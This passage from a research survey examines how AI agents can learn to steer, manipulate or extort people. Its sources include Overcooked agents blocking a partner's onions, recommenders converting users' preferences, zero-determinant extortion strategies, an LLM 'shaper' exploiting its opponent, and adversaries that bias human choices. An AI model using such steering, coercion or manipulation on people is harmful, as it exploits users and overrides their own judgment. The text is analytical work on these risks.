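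An agent could easily miss this tactic in training, even though it would raise the score. If it picks among six actions at random, it has a 1 in 7,776 chance of standing still five times in a row, and it also has to be on the right square. That still happens often over billions of steps, but the agent then has to connect a later gain with five steps that earned nothing.

### When the agent can change what the person wants

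In the kitchen, tomato soup is worth double whatever the partner thinks of it. Many systems instead take their score from the person, for example from her clicks or ratings, and then a change in her also changes the yardstick. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 Overcooked study, examined this problem with a different group: Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the person a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges an action. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ affects both what happens next and who will be judging it:

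$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This resembles the model in which a partner has a hidden strategy that the agent can shift, except that here the hidden part also sets the score. A developer has to choose which version of the person does the scoring. One natural choice is to let her judge each moment as she is at that moment, which gives the objective

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

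Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come close to this, because each click comes from the user in her current state. They illustrate the danger with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he is shown scores −100 points, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100 points. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so an agent that plans over three or more steps should convert him. Bob's later satisfaction is real, but he would have objected to the plan at the start.

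Whether an agent influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, so Carroll and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have under inaction. They prove that this incentive must arise in a simple class of cases, where the person has two possible states and a particular action by the agent moves her irreversibly from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then for a long enough planning horizon (the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward), every optimal policy changes her.

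As with the onions, a one-off loss can't outweigh a lasting gain if the gain lasts long enough. The theorem assumes that the agent's actions always have the same effect and that the change is permanent, and it doesn't specify how long the gain must last. Real people waver and change back, which reduces the gain but doesn't necessarily remove it.

Training agents to look only a few steps ahead rules out slow kinds of influence and removes the incentive for others, but it can also hide the harm done by quick ones. In the kitchen, a 10-step horizon removes the reason to block but not the reason to lie, because the lie takes one step and is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement today and erodes her trust later. A recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will not, which was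 among the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

Other choices of judge also have problems. When language models are fine-tuned on human ratings, people usually compare answers after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues liken to scoring everything by the person's preferences at the end. Under that objective, the best policy is to convert Bob, even in a single step, because his earlier objection no longer counts. Scoring by the person's original preferences can also reward influence, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either can reward undesirable influence or is so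 cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

One can fairly object that this notion of influence covers too much, since good language tutors and therapists also change what people believe and enjoy. Carroll and colleagues accept this and point out that one can retell the Bob example with the same numbers so that the influence seems desirable. The mathematics can therefore show that an agent has a reason to change someone, but not whether the change would be desirable. Their baseline of inaction can also be hard to define, a problem that also arises with threats and offers. It is fairly clear what inaction means for a recommender, but less clear for an assistant that someone has relied on for years and that would do harm by going silent.

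The incentive is stronger when people's behaviour is easier to change. *Performative Power* (2022) formalises this for a firm that predicts its users' behaviour. The firm can learn, by fitting its predictions to users as they are, or steer, by pushing them towards behaviour that suits it better. The more users respond to changes in its algorithm, the more the firm can gain from steering, and if they barely respond, it can't do better than learning from the data it observes. A monopoly may have considerable power to steer. In the kitchen example, this power is roughly the 0.6, and the best policy would change if the partner could easily leave and cook with someone else.

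### Skills that serve cooperation and coercion

Steering requires only that the agent can predict a person's reactions. Dafoe and colleagues make a broader argument, which is about what an agent is able to do rather than what its reward favours. Cooperation, they say, depends on understanding other people, communicating with them and making commitments that they believe. Coercion depends on the same abilities:

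- *Understanding.* A partner who knows what someone needs can help her get it. The same knowledge shows where she is vulnerable and which loss she would pay most to avoid.
- *Communication.* When interests partly conflict, an agent has to learn to send messages that others take as honest and to spot dishonest ones. An agent that makes threats also needs others to believe it.
- *Commitment.* Whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible.

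They add that an agent may pick up coercive abilities as a by-product of learning to cooperate. Training can't easily leave these abilities out, because cooperation among people often rests on the threat of punishment, and because competition between groups is one of the best ways to develop cooperative skill. A better cooperator will therefore often be more capable of coercion, but it also needs a reason to coerce before it will do so.

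A shared reward can still favour threats, even though a penalty for the partner is also a penalty for the agent. Suppose that in the withheld-help case the partner has tomatoes on her side of the counter, and the agent stops passing onions until she switches to tomatoes. She may have been using onions because she doesn't know about the bonus, or because she likes onion soup. If a fraction $q$ of partners switch at once and the rest make no soup, the team earns $2q$ points per step on average, compared with 1 if the agent keeps passing onions. Refusing to pass onions therefore raises the team's average reward if more than half of all partners switch.

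If the agent gives up after 5 steps, a 20-step game earns 40 points with partners who switch and 15 with those who don't, or $15 + 25q$ on average. That beats 20 points as long as more than one partner in five switches. Giving up early reduces the points lost when a threat fails, but a partner who expects it has good reason to wait, so an agent that makes threats benefits from commitment. A person who shares the losses might well relent, and her partner knows this, whereas an agent whose policy was fixed in training to hold out will do so however many points they both lose.

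Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill still tend to make people better off overall. One reason is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so any harm falls on outsiders. Another is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. If two chess players both train hard, for example, neither gains much of an advantage. Gains in skills that merely move wealth from one party to another should cancel most completely. They argue that even gains in destructive skills often cancel out through deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than small parasitic ones.

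The comparison with chess assumes that both players train. An agent can learn from a vast number of games or conversations, while the person it works with has one lifetime of experience and doesn't improve when the developer releases a new version. If only one side improves, the other has no gains to offset it. Dafoe and colleagues allow for this by limiting their hypothesis to "broadly distributed" gains. A person could restore some of the balance by using her own agent to check what the other one tells her, but she would have to be able to trust that agent.

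The argument that cooperation benefits both parties by definition is also weaker here. It holds only if cooperation means improving both parties' welfare, but agents train on a score. When an agent blocks the onions, the team's score goes up, but the partner may be worse off.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that may favour cooperation over coercion. A channel for non-binding messages is probably one, since the receiver can ignore it if it doesn't help her. Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether joint commitments, such as contracts, are safer than unilateral ones. A 2012 result in game theory shows how much a unilateral commitment can achieve.

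### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. For example, each might receive 0.30 if both cooperate and 0.10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.50 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, a player always does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for this repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It makes the two players' long-run scores equal.

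Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that many simple strategies can force an *unequal* split. Game theorists had generally assumed that none could. Their proof uses determinants, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

Call the players X and Y. X's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: $p_1$ if both cooperated, $p_2$ if only X did, $p_3$ if only Y did and $p_4$ if neither did. Let $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4$ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes over a very long game. X cooperates in a share $v_1 + v_2$ of all rounds. But every round follows another one, so this share must also equal $v_1p_1 + v_2p_2 + v_3p_3 + v_4p_4$. Subtracting one from the other gives

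$$v_1(p_1 - 1) + v_2(p_2 - 1) + v_3\,p_3 + v_4\,p_4 = 0$$

Y's choices affect the shares $v$, but the equation holds whatever Y does, and X alone chooses the numbers that multiply the shares. X can therefore make these numbers proportional to a combination of the payoffs. Write $X_i$ and $Y_i$ for what the two players receive in outcome $i$, and $P$ for the payoff when both defect. X sets

$$(p_1 - 1,\; p_2 - 1,\; p_3,\; p_4)_i = \phi\,\big[(X_i - P) - \chi\,(Y_i - P)\big]$$

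where $\chi$ is the *extortion factor* and $\phi$ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Putting this into the equation above turns the payoffs into the long-run average scores $s_X$ and $s_Y$:

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

Whatever Y does, X's gain over mutual defection will be $\chi$ times Y's gain. With $\chi = 1$ and a suitable $\phi$, the formula gives tit for tat. The table gives the four probabilities for $\chi = 3$, with $\phi$ at its largest possible value, $1/1.3$.

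| Previous round | X's payoff minus 0.10 | Y's payoff minus 0.10 | X's minus 3 × Y's | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.692 |
| Only X cooperated | −0.10 | 0.40 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Only Y cooperated | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.538 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X never cooperates after Y has defected. When Y cooperates, X usually cooperates in the next round, but not always. To Y, X could look like a slightly unreliable partner.

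Suppose Y always cooperates. If X cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds, then $x = 0.692x + 0.538(1-x)$, which gives $x = 0.636$. X earns $0.636 \times 0.30 + 0.364 \times 0.50 = 0.373$ per round, and Y earns $0.636 \times 0.30 = 0.191$. Compared with mutual defection, X gains 0.273 and Y gains 0.091. If Y instead cooperates at random half the time, X gets 0.256 and Y gets 0.152. If Y always defects, both get 0.10. Full cooperation is therefore Y's best reply, even though X gains three times as much from it. Together they earn 0.564, slightly less than the 0.60 that two fair players would earn.

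X can demand more, but only up to a point. With a factor of 10, X would get about 0.41 and Y about 0.13. As the factor grows without limit, Y's best score falls towards 0.10 and Y loses any reason to cooperate.

Whether this counts as extortion depends on the baseline, as it does with other proposals. X's strategy leaves Y better off than mutual defection would but worse off than fair play would, so it is an offer by the first standard and extortion by the second. X announces no terms, so Y has to infer them from the pattern of rewards.

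### Who can resist it

Press and Dyson show that Y can't escape the relation by remembering more of the game than X does, or by changing strategy quickly. In simulations with a factor of 5, every player they tried who adjusted to raise his own score ended up giving X the largest possible score, though they did not prove that this always happens.

Y can resist if X might change strategy. Press and Dyson say that Y then has a *theory of mind* about X, meaning that he sees X as someone who can respond to what he does. He can defect and accept a loss of 0.091 per round, knowing that X loses 0.273, and wait for a fairer split. The game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. But if X has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, Y's resistance achieves nothing. A deployed agent with a fixed policy is much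 like X in this second case, unless its developer is watching and prepared to retrain it.

In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), the mathematician Mike Shulman objected to claims that extortion had overturned the case for fair play. He points out that extortion works best against a single opponent who adapts. Against tit for tat, an extortioner ends up in mutual defection. In a computer tournament with about 20 strategies, an extortion strategy with a factor of 2 beat almost every opponent but came second to last in total points.

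In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that more generous strategies can replace extortion when strategies evolve in a large population, because two extortioners who meet gain nothing over mutual defection. In a population of two, however, extortion spreads. Removing extortioners from their simulations lowered average payoffs, because extortioners help a population of constant defectors start cooperating.

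These results are reassuring about societies of similar players, but less so about an assistant with many users. The assistant may never meet a copy of itself, so it may avoid the mutual defection that ruins extortioners in a population. Users who can leave for a competitor would put a different pressure on it. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Players withheld cooperation in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), but *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion did better in long games when people knew they were playing a computer.

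More fundamentally, extortion requires the players to have separate payoffs. If both receive the same score ($s_X = s_Y$), the relation with a factor of 3 can hold only when that score is 0.10. An agent with a fully shared reward has no larger share to take. It may still have reason to block or withhold to raise the common score. But extortion in this sense is possible only if the agent's reward differs from the person's, for instance because it includes a company's sales.

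### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson found these strategies by algebra. For trained agents, the question is whether ordinary reward maximisation leads to anything similar. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, show how it could. They consider an agent whose partner plays many games and updates her policy after each one by a fixed rule. If the agent's reward adds up over all $M$ games instead of one, the problem becomes

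$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(\pi_m, h_m)\right]$$

where $\pi_m$ and $h_m$ are the two players' policies in game $m$, and $J$ is the agent's expected reward in that game. Since $h_{m+1}$ depends on what happened in game $m$, the agent can give up reward now to teach its partner something useful. This is the onion calculation again, with games in place of time steps. Standard reinforcement learning can in principle solve it, as long as only one of the players looks this far ahead.

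*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied the process in stages, using a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The researchers first trained a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, against many simple opponents with randomly chosen strategies. It learned to work out during a game who it was facing and switch to the best reply, without any change to its weights. The researchers then froze this adaptable player and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first player by exploiting its readiness to adapt, the same trait that makes an agent a good partner for strangers.

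When the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. This result supports, and goes slightly beyond, the reply by Dafoe and colleagues that coercive gains can cancel. The previous step, in which only one side was learning, supports the worry about that reply. Cooperation also depended on how the agents were trained. In the full experiment, they played half their games with another learner and half with simple opponents, and they learned to cooperate. They ended in mutual defection when the simple opponents were removed or when a label revealed who the opponent was.

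Language models can also learn to shape how an opponent learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both learned in the ordinary way, they settled on mutual defection and each earned 1 point per round. The researchers then made one copy a "shaper". It saw a running tally of past outcomes and updated its weights only after its opponent had updated several times, so its training could reward it for affecting the opponent's learning. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the opponent earned 0.10.

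That is worse for the opponent than Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves a player who gives in better off than under mutual defection. Here the opponent would have gained by defecting, but its own learning had led it to keep cooperating. According to the researchers, the shaper cooperated long enough to keep the opponent cooperating and then slowly stopped. The models could only output single-letter moves, so the shaper did not persuade or threaten in words. The experiment also involved no people, and a person might notice after a few rounds that she was getting nothing.

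The same method had much better effects under different incentives. In the stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they both take a risk, ordinary learners usually settled for the safe option and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players earned 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation, the opponent's score rose from 1 to 2.86. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the closest of their variants to a shared reward. This made it stable for the shaper to cooperate while the opponent defected, which left the shaper open to exploitation.

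## Experiments in which game-playing programs steered people

In theory, an agent will steer a person or hold out for a larger share if people respond as its calculation assumes. Researchers have tested whether people do in Overcooked, simple choice tasks and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Joining pieces of recorded behaviour

Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could steer people without having practised on them. They used *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. For their first experiment, they recorded 25 games of 1,200 time steps between pairs of people. Twenty were ordinary games. In the other five, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the scoring so that in one kitchen a soup earned double if the agent's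 human partner delivered it, and another kitchen had the tomato bonus. They recalculated the rewards in the recorded games under the new rules and trained the agent on those games.

Nobody in the recordings passed a plate to a partner to get her to serve. But people sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and people who found a plate beside them sometimes gave up what they were doing and served the soup. The method can join these two pieces because it learns a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Training adjusts the estimates until they roughly satisfy

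$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation.

Suppose that in one recording a plate lies next to a player, and 15 steps later she delivers a soup worth 40 points. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the situation with the plate beside her is worth about 34.4 points. In another recording, a player puts a plate down in the same place, but the pair then serve nothing. The method still values putting the plate down at about 34.1 points, because it leads to the situation worth 34.4 points in the first recording. The agent can therefore learn a sequence of actions that no recorded pair played from start to finish.

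This kind of learning can easily go wrong, because nothing in the recordings corrects an estimate that is far too high for an action nobody tried. Hong and colleagues used a version that lowers the estimates for such actions. It keeps the agent close to things people have done, but the agent need not do them in the same order.

Ten people then played a total of 30 games, each 400 steps long, with each method in each kitchen. The offline agent scored higher than an agent trained to imitate the recorded players, one trained to imitate only the ten best games, and one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In one game, the offline agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and left to fetch ingredients for the next soup. Its partner dropped the onion she was carrying and served the soup. The researchers checked the recordings and found that nobody had passed a plate this way.

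### Blocking the onions, and a partner who could not be moved

The second experiment was about changing what a partner does for the rest of the game, which requires an estimate of her current strategy, the hidden $z$ in the researchers' model. As in GAMMA, one neural network summarises play in a few numbers, and another uses them to predict the partner's next action. Here the summary has eight numbers and covers only the last four situations, so it can change during a game. Training penalised sudden jumps in the numbers between steps, since people don't usually change their plans at every step. The agent's policy receives these numbers along with the positions of the cooks and the food, so it can respond differently to a partner heading for the onions than to one who has already switched to tomatoes.

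This experiment also used different recordings. In 20 games in each of two kitchens, one player knew about the tomato bonus, while the other knew only that she lacked some information. The informed player had good reason to redirect the other, so the agent could learn from real attempts at influence, which the first recordings had lacked.

The same ten people played with the agents. In the researchers' example game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until it estimated that she was no longer going for them, then went back to cooking. It scored higher than agents that saw only the current situation, and higher than an agent that saw the same recent history but had no separate training in summarising it.

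Hong and colleagues tested whether an agent scored higher simply because it was a better cook. They paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever anyone else did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage appeared only with partners who could change their behaviour. They also report that teams with people scored far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because the first soup takes a while to cook and people improve with practice.

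The scripted partner doesn't rule out the possibility that the agents did better partly by adapting to people. An agent that can tell what its partner is doing may fit in with her better without changing her behaviour, and this skill is of little use with a partner who always does the same thing. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) used estimates of partners' strategies to adapt to them, and in a study with 119 people its agent scored higher than one trained with GAMMA. The agents of Hong and colleagues probably did steer people, but we don't know how much of their advantage came from steering. Hong and colleagues illustrate each tactic with a single game and don't report how often the agents used it.

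Hong and colleagues compare such an agent to a coach because their players did better under the new scoring than they would have alone. They warn that the same influence would do harm if the agent had the wrong objective. Other researchers have continued this work with robots. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots choose actions that lead both teammates and opponents into situations where their next moves will reveal their goals.

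### Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

In Overcooked the agent and the person at least shared a score. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents that they call adversaries, whose only reward came from getting people to behave in a chosen way. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a partner model on their choices.
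2. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning against this model, with a reward whenever the model behaves as intended.
3. Let the trained adversary run the task for new people.

In the first task, a person chose between a square on the left and a square on the right 100 times. Each choice produced either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not make the target pay more often. The partner model was based on the recorded choices of 484 people. The 157 new people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from two equally rewarded squares.

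Simulations with the partner model show how the adversary did this. It first put a reward behind the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square on trials when the player was unlikely to choose it, so they went unseen. If the player tried the other square and found nothing, she usually returned to the target on the next trial, and the adversary learned to put a reward behind the other square on that trial.

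Although each smiling face was genuine, the adversary controlled which facts people discovered, and it chose them so that sensible learning would lead to a mistaken preference. This fits the definition of manipulation better than that of an offer or a threat. It was not coercion, because both squares remained available and nobody made a threat.

The tactics depended on an accurate model of people. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning rule for artificial agents. This adversary got Q-learning agents to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the model of human players to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data also did better in simulation (76.4%) than with real people, possibly because the people in the training data differed from those in the test. It may also have pushed its partner model into situations that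 ordinary players rarely reach, where the model's predictions are less reliable.

The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase over the 9.5 made when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but kept enough of them earlier that people could not save their attention for the end.

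The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to invest. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose what share of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of the adversary, one to earn as much as possible for itself and the other to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

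The selfish version at first returned large shares, up to 75% when someone had invested very little. Once people trusted it with more money, it cut the repayments sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round. It played with 209 people and earned significantly more than the fair version or a partner that moved at random. The fair version played with 155 people. When someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30% of the resulting 30, leaving each player with roughly 20. People invested more with it as the game went on, and the gap in earnings was smaller.

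The selfish version's plan is much like that of the language model Garcia Segura and colleagues trained as a shaper, but here it worked on people. The fair version also steered people. It used the same kind of partner model and the same learning algorithm, and differed only in its reward.

The participants had little reason to resist. They earned 40 cents for taking part plus a cent per smiling face or unit, and they probably had no strong feelings about two squares on a screen. Dezfouli described the research as theoretical but its implications as "potentially quite staggering" in *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where he worked.

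### Simpler methods and people who resist

Choices in the two-square task can be biased without a trained adversary. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports on a competition in which teams of academics designed reward schedules to do this, some with mathematical models of choice and others with psychological rules of thumb. The rules again required 25 rewards for each option over 100 trials, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the teams. Some schedules were fixed in advance, while others could adapt to the person's choices. More than 3,000 people took part, according to Technion UK (2025), and the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a computational model of choice.

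*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision making* (2025) describes an algorithm based on the idea that people value regularity. It won an international challenge to bias people's preferences. The algorithm rewarded one option in a changing but easily followed pattern and the other without such a pattern. People chose the regular option twice as often as the other, or about 67% of the time, even though this left them relatively worse off. Dezfouli and colleagues achieved a similar rate, 70%, with a neural network trained on hundreds of people.

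In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the choice task and the self-control task with a much smaller and more interpretable network. They looked at where a person's preference settles when her choices go unrewarded. It normally settled slightly to one side of indifference, but under an adversary it settled well to the other side. About 36% of people resisted, and these people had been nearly indifferent to begin with. A person's behaviour beforehand predicted how easily an adversary would steer her, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose that auditors use such a measurement to look for covert steering in a platform's records, but a platform could also use it to find the people who are easiest to steer.

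### Refusing an unfair partner

People in the choice tasks couldn't see that a program was arranging their rewards, so they couldn't object, but players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma see every move the other player makes. In a 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 first-year biology students each play 60 rounds with one of four computer programs. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that the other player was a program.

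The strongly extortionate program used the strategy worked out earlier for an extortion factor of 3, with the same payoffs in euros. The strongly generous program always cooperated after the student had cooperated, and sometimes after she had defected. If the two failed to cooperate fully, the generous program lost more than the student. The other two programs were milder versions of these. The researchers wrote all four strategies into the programs, whereas Meulemans and colleagues found that trained agents learned similar extortionate policies on their own when their opponents were naive learners.

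With any of the four programs, a student would earn most by cooperating in every round. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than each opponent, as they must in theory, but they still earned little. The strongly extortionate program earned €0.192 per round, when it would have earned about €0.373 with a fully cooperative partner. Its generous counterpart earned €0.237. Overall, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

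The students' refusal reduced their own earnings. They made an average of €7.65 with the strongly extortionate program and €16.78 with the strongly generous one, on top of a €10 attendance fee. A student who cooperated 10% less often with the strongly extortionate program reduced its earnings by 2.9 cents per round and her own by 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe refusal as costly punishment, in which each cent a student gave up cost the program about 2.6 cents.

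With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortioners, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a significant increase, and a third of the students did not cooperate at all in the last ten rounds. A failure to work out that cooperation was in their interest probably does not explain the difference. The programs act partly at random and 60 rounds is not long, but the generous programs were just as hard to figure out and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

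The students may not have needed to recognise extortion to protect themselves from it. Across the experiment, they cooperated 81.1% of the time if the other player had just cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. Someone who responds in kind will cooperate less with a partner that cooperates less, even without working out the partner's strategy.

Refusing could not get any student a better deal, because the programs never changed, but it could affect which program a developer would choose. Developers who picked between these programs by what they earned with people, or who trained an agent on games with people like these students, would end up with the generous strategy.

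### Longer games against a known computer

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the result would hold when people played for longer or knew that their opponent was a computer. They used the same strong versions of the two strategies with 256 students, in eight groups of 32. The groups differed in which strategy they faced, whether they played 60 or 500 rounds, and whether they knew they were playing a computer. Mutual cooperation earned each side 3 points per round, and mutual defection earned each side 1 point.

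When students did not know they were playing a computer, generosity earned more than extortion, and its lead was larger over 500 rounds than over 60. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. Extortion earned more only when students knew and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.943 points per round compared with 2.263 for generosity. With an extortion factor of 3, a student whose opponent averages 2.943 points gets about 1.65. The students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. By the final 60 rounds, the extortioner was earning 3.127 points per round, more than it could have got from constant mutual cooperation.

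It made sense for these students to give in, because giving in to a program that will never change earns more than holding out, and they had 500 rounds to learn this. Wang and colleagues suggest that people also expect less fairness from a machine than from a person. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, and they leave open whether people would give in as readily to a human opponent known to follow a fixed strategy. Either way, knowing that the other player was a machine made people easier to exploit in the long game, which weakens the case for labelling machines as a way to protect people from them.

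Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%. When people could chat before every round, the most common strategy with a human partner was tit for tat, used by an estimated 40% of players. With the model, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever happened, used by an estimated 40% of players, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. People who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only about half the time.

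These results don't show that people would have put up with extortion. GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people had little to punish. Anwar and Georgalos point out that in such games, someone who would have retaliated looks the same as someone who never would. The games were also short, with a 20% chance of ending after each round, whereas extortion needed 500 rounds in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

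### When refusal stops working

Refusing a deal protects people if they notice that it is unfair, if refusing hurts the other side enough to matter, and if the other side can't easily find someone else. Several experiments in which people extorted other people show what happens when one of these conditions isn't met. In these experiments, noticing the unfairness gave people the least protection on its own.

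D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which only one of the two players could exploit the other. That player met a new partner in every round. Some partners saw only the player's most recent move, while others saw how often the player had cooperated. None of the 27 players whose partners saw only the last move earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. Among the 29 whose partners saw how often they had cooperated, 10 earned more than that when they chose round by round, and 17 did when they had to submit a strategy in advance.

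The record helped the exploiter keep an unfair arrangement stable, because partners earned more by cooperating as long as he cooperated more than a quarter of the time. A partner who could see that he cooperated in three rounds out of four knew that she was getting a poor deal, but that she would do worse by defecting. He had to keep up the record, since new partners would defect if it fell too low. A partner who saw only one move could not enforce such an arrangement, because she could not distinguish a regular cooperator from someone who had cooperated once.

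Punishment fails if the extortioner has something to gain outside the game. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, one student would receive a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10% ahead of the other. Students without a bonus earned about €11 in the whole game. Ten of the 18 students offered the bonus won it, many by playing extortionately. Their partners fought back by defecting, and the extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus. But the extortioners did not become more cooperative, because the bonus more than made up for the loss.

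Partners rated how much they would like to play with the same person again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). They gave these extortioners an average of 5.1, while generous players in the games without a bonus got 2.0. A bad reputation would badly hurt an extortioner if partners could choose whom to play with, but in this experiment they could not. An agent that earned its developer a commission would be in a similar position to the students with the bonus, because the other player's refusal would reduce only part of its reward.

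Refusing can also put more money at risk than a person is willing to lose. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups had ten rounds to pay into a common fund. In a group of six, each player started with €40, and the group had to collect €120. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had kept. In one group, three players together paid €16 less than their fair share, and the other three made up exactly that amount. In 73 of 135 games, played by groups of different kinds, the fairer players covered the whole shortfall. The researchers suggest that people tolerated this because refusing put all their remaining money at risk, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it loses them relatively little. In groups of 18 where each person decided for themselves, selfish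 players could not reliably get others to pay for them.

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) tested the third condition most directly, in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. In each group, one student, the central player, played the prisoner's dilemma separately with two others for 60 rounds. In 29 of the groups, a fourth student waited without earning anything, and after every ten rounds the central player could replace one of the partners with this student. In another 17 groups, the central player had to keep the same two partners.

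The researchers classed central players as extortionate if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but made it worthwhile for the partners to cooperate. Only one of the 17 central players who had to keep their partners was extortionate, compared with 13 of the 29 who could replace them. The table compares extortionate central players with the others in the 29 groups that allowed replacement. Earnings are in cents per game played in a round.

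| Central player | Central player cooperated | Partners cooperated | Central player earned | Partners earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (13) | 37.1% | 59.2% | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Other (16) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

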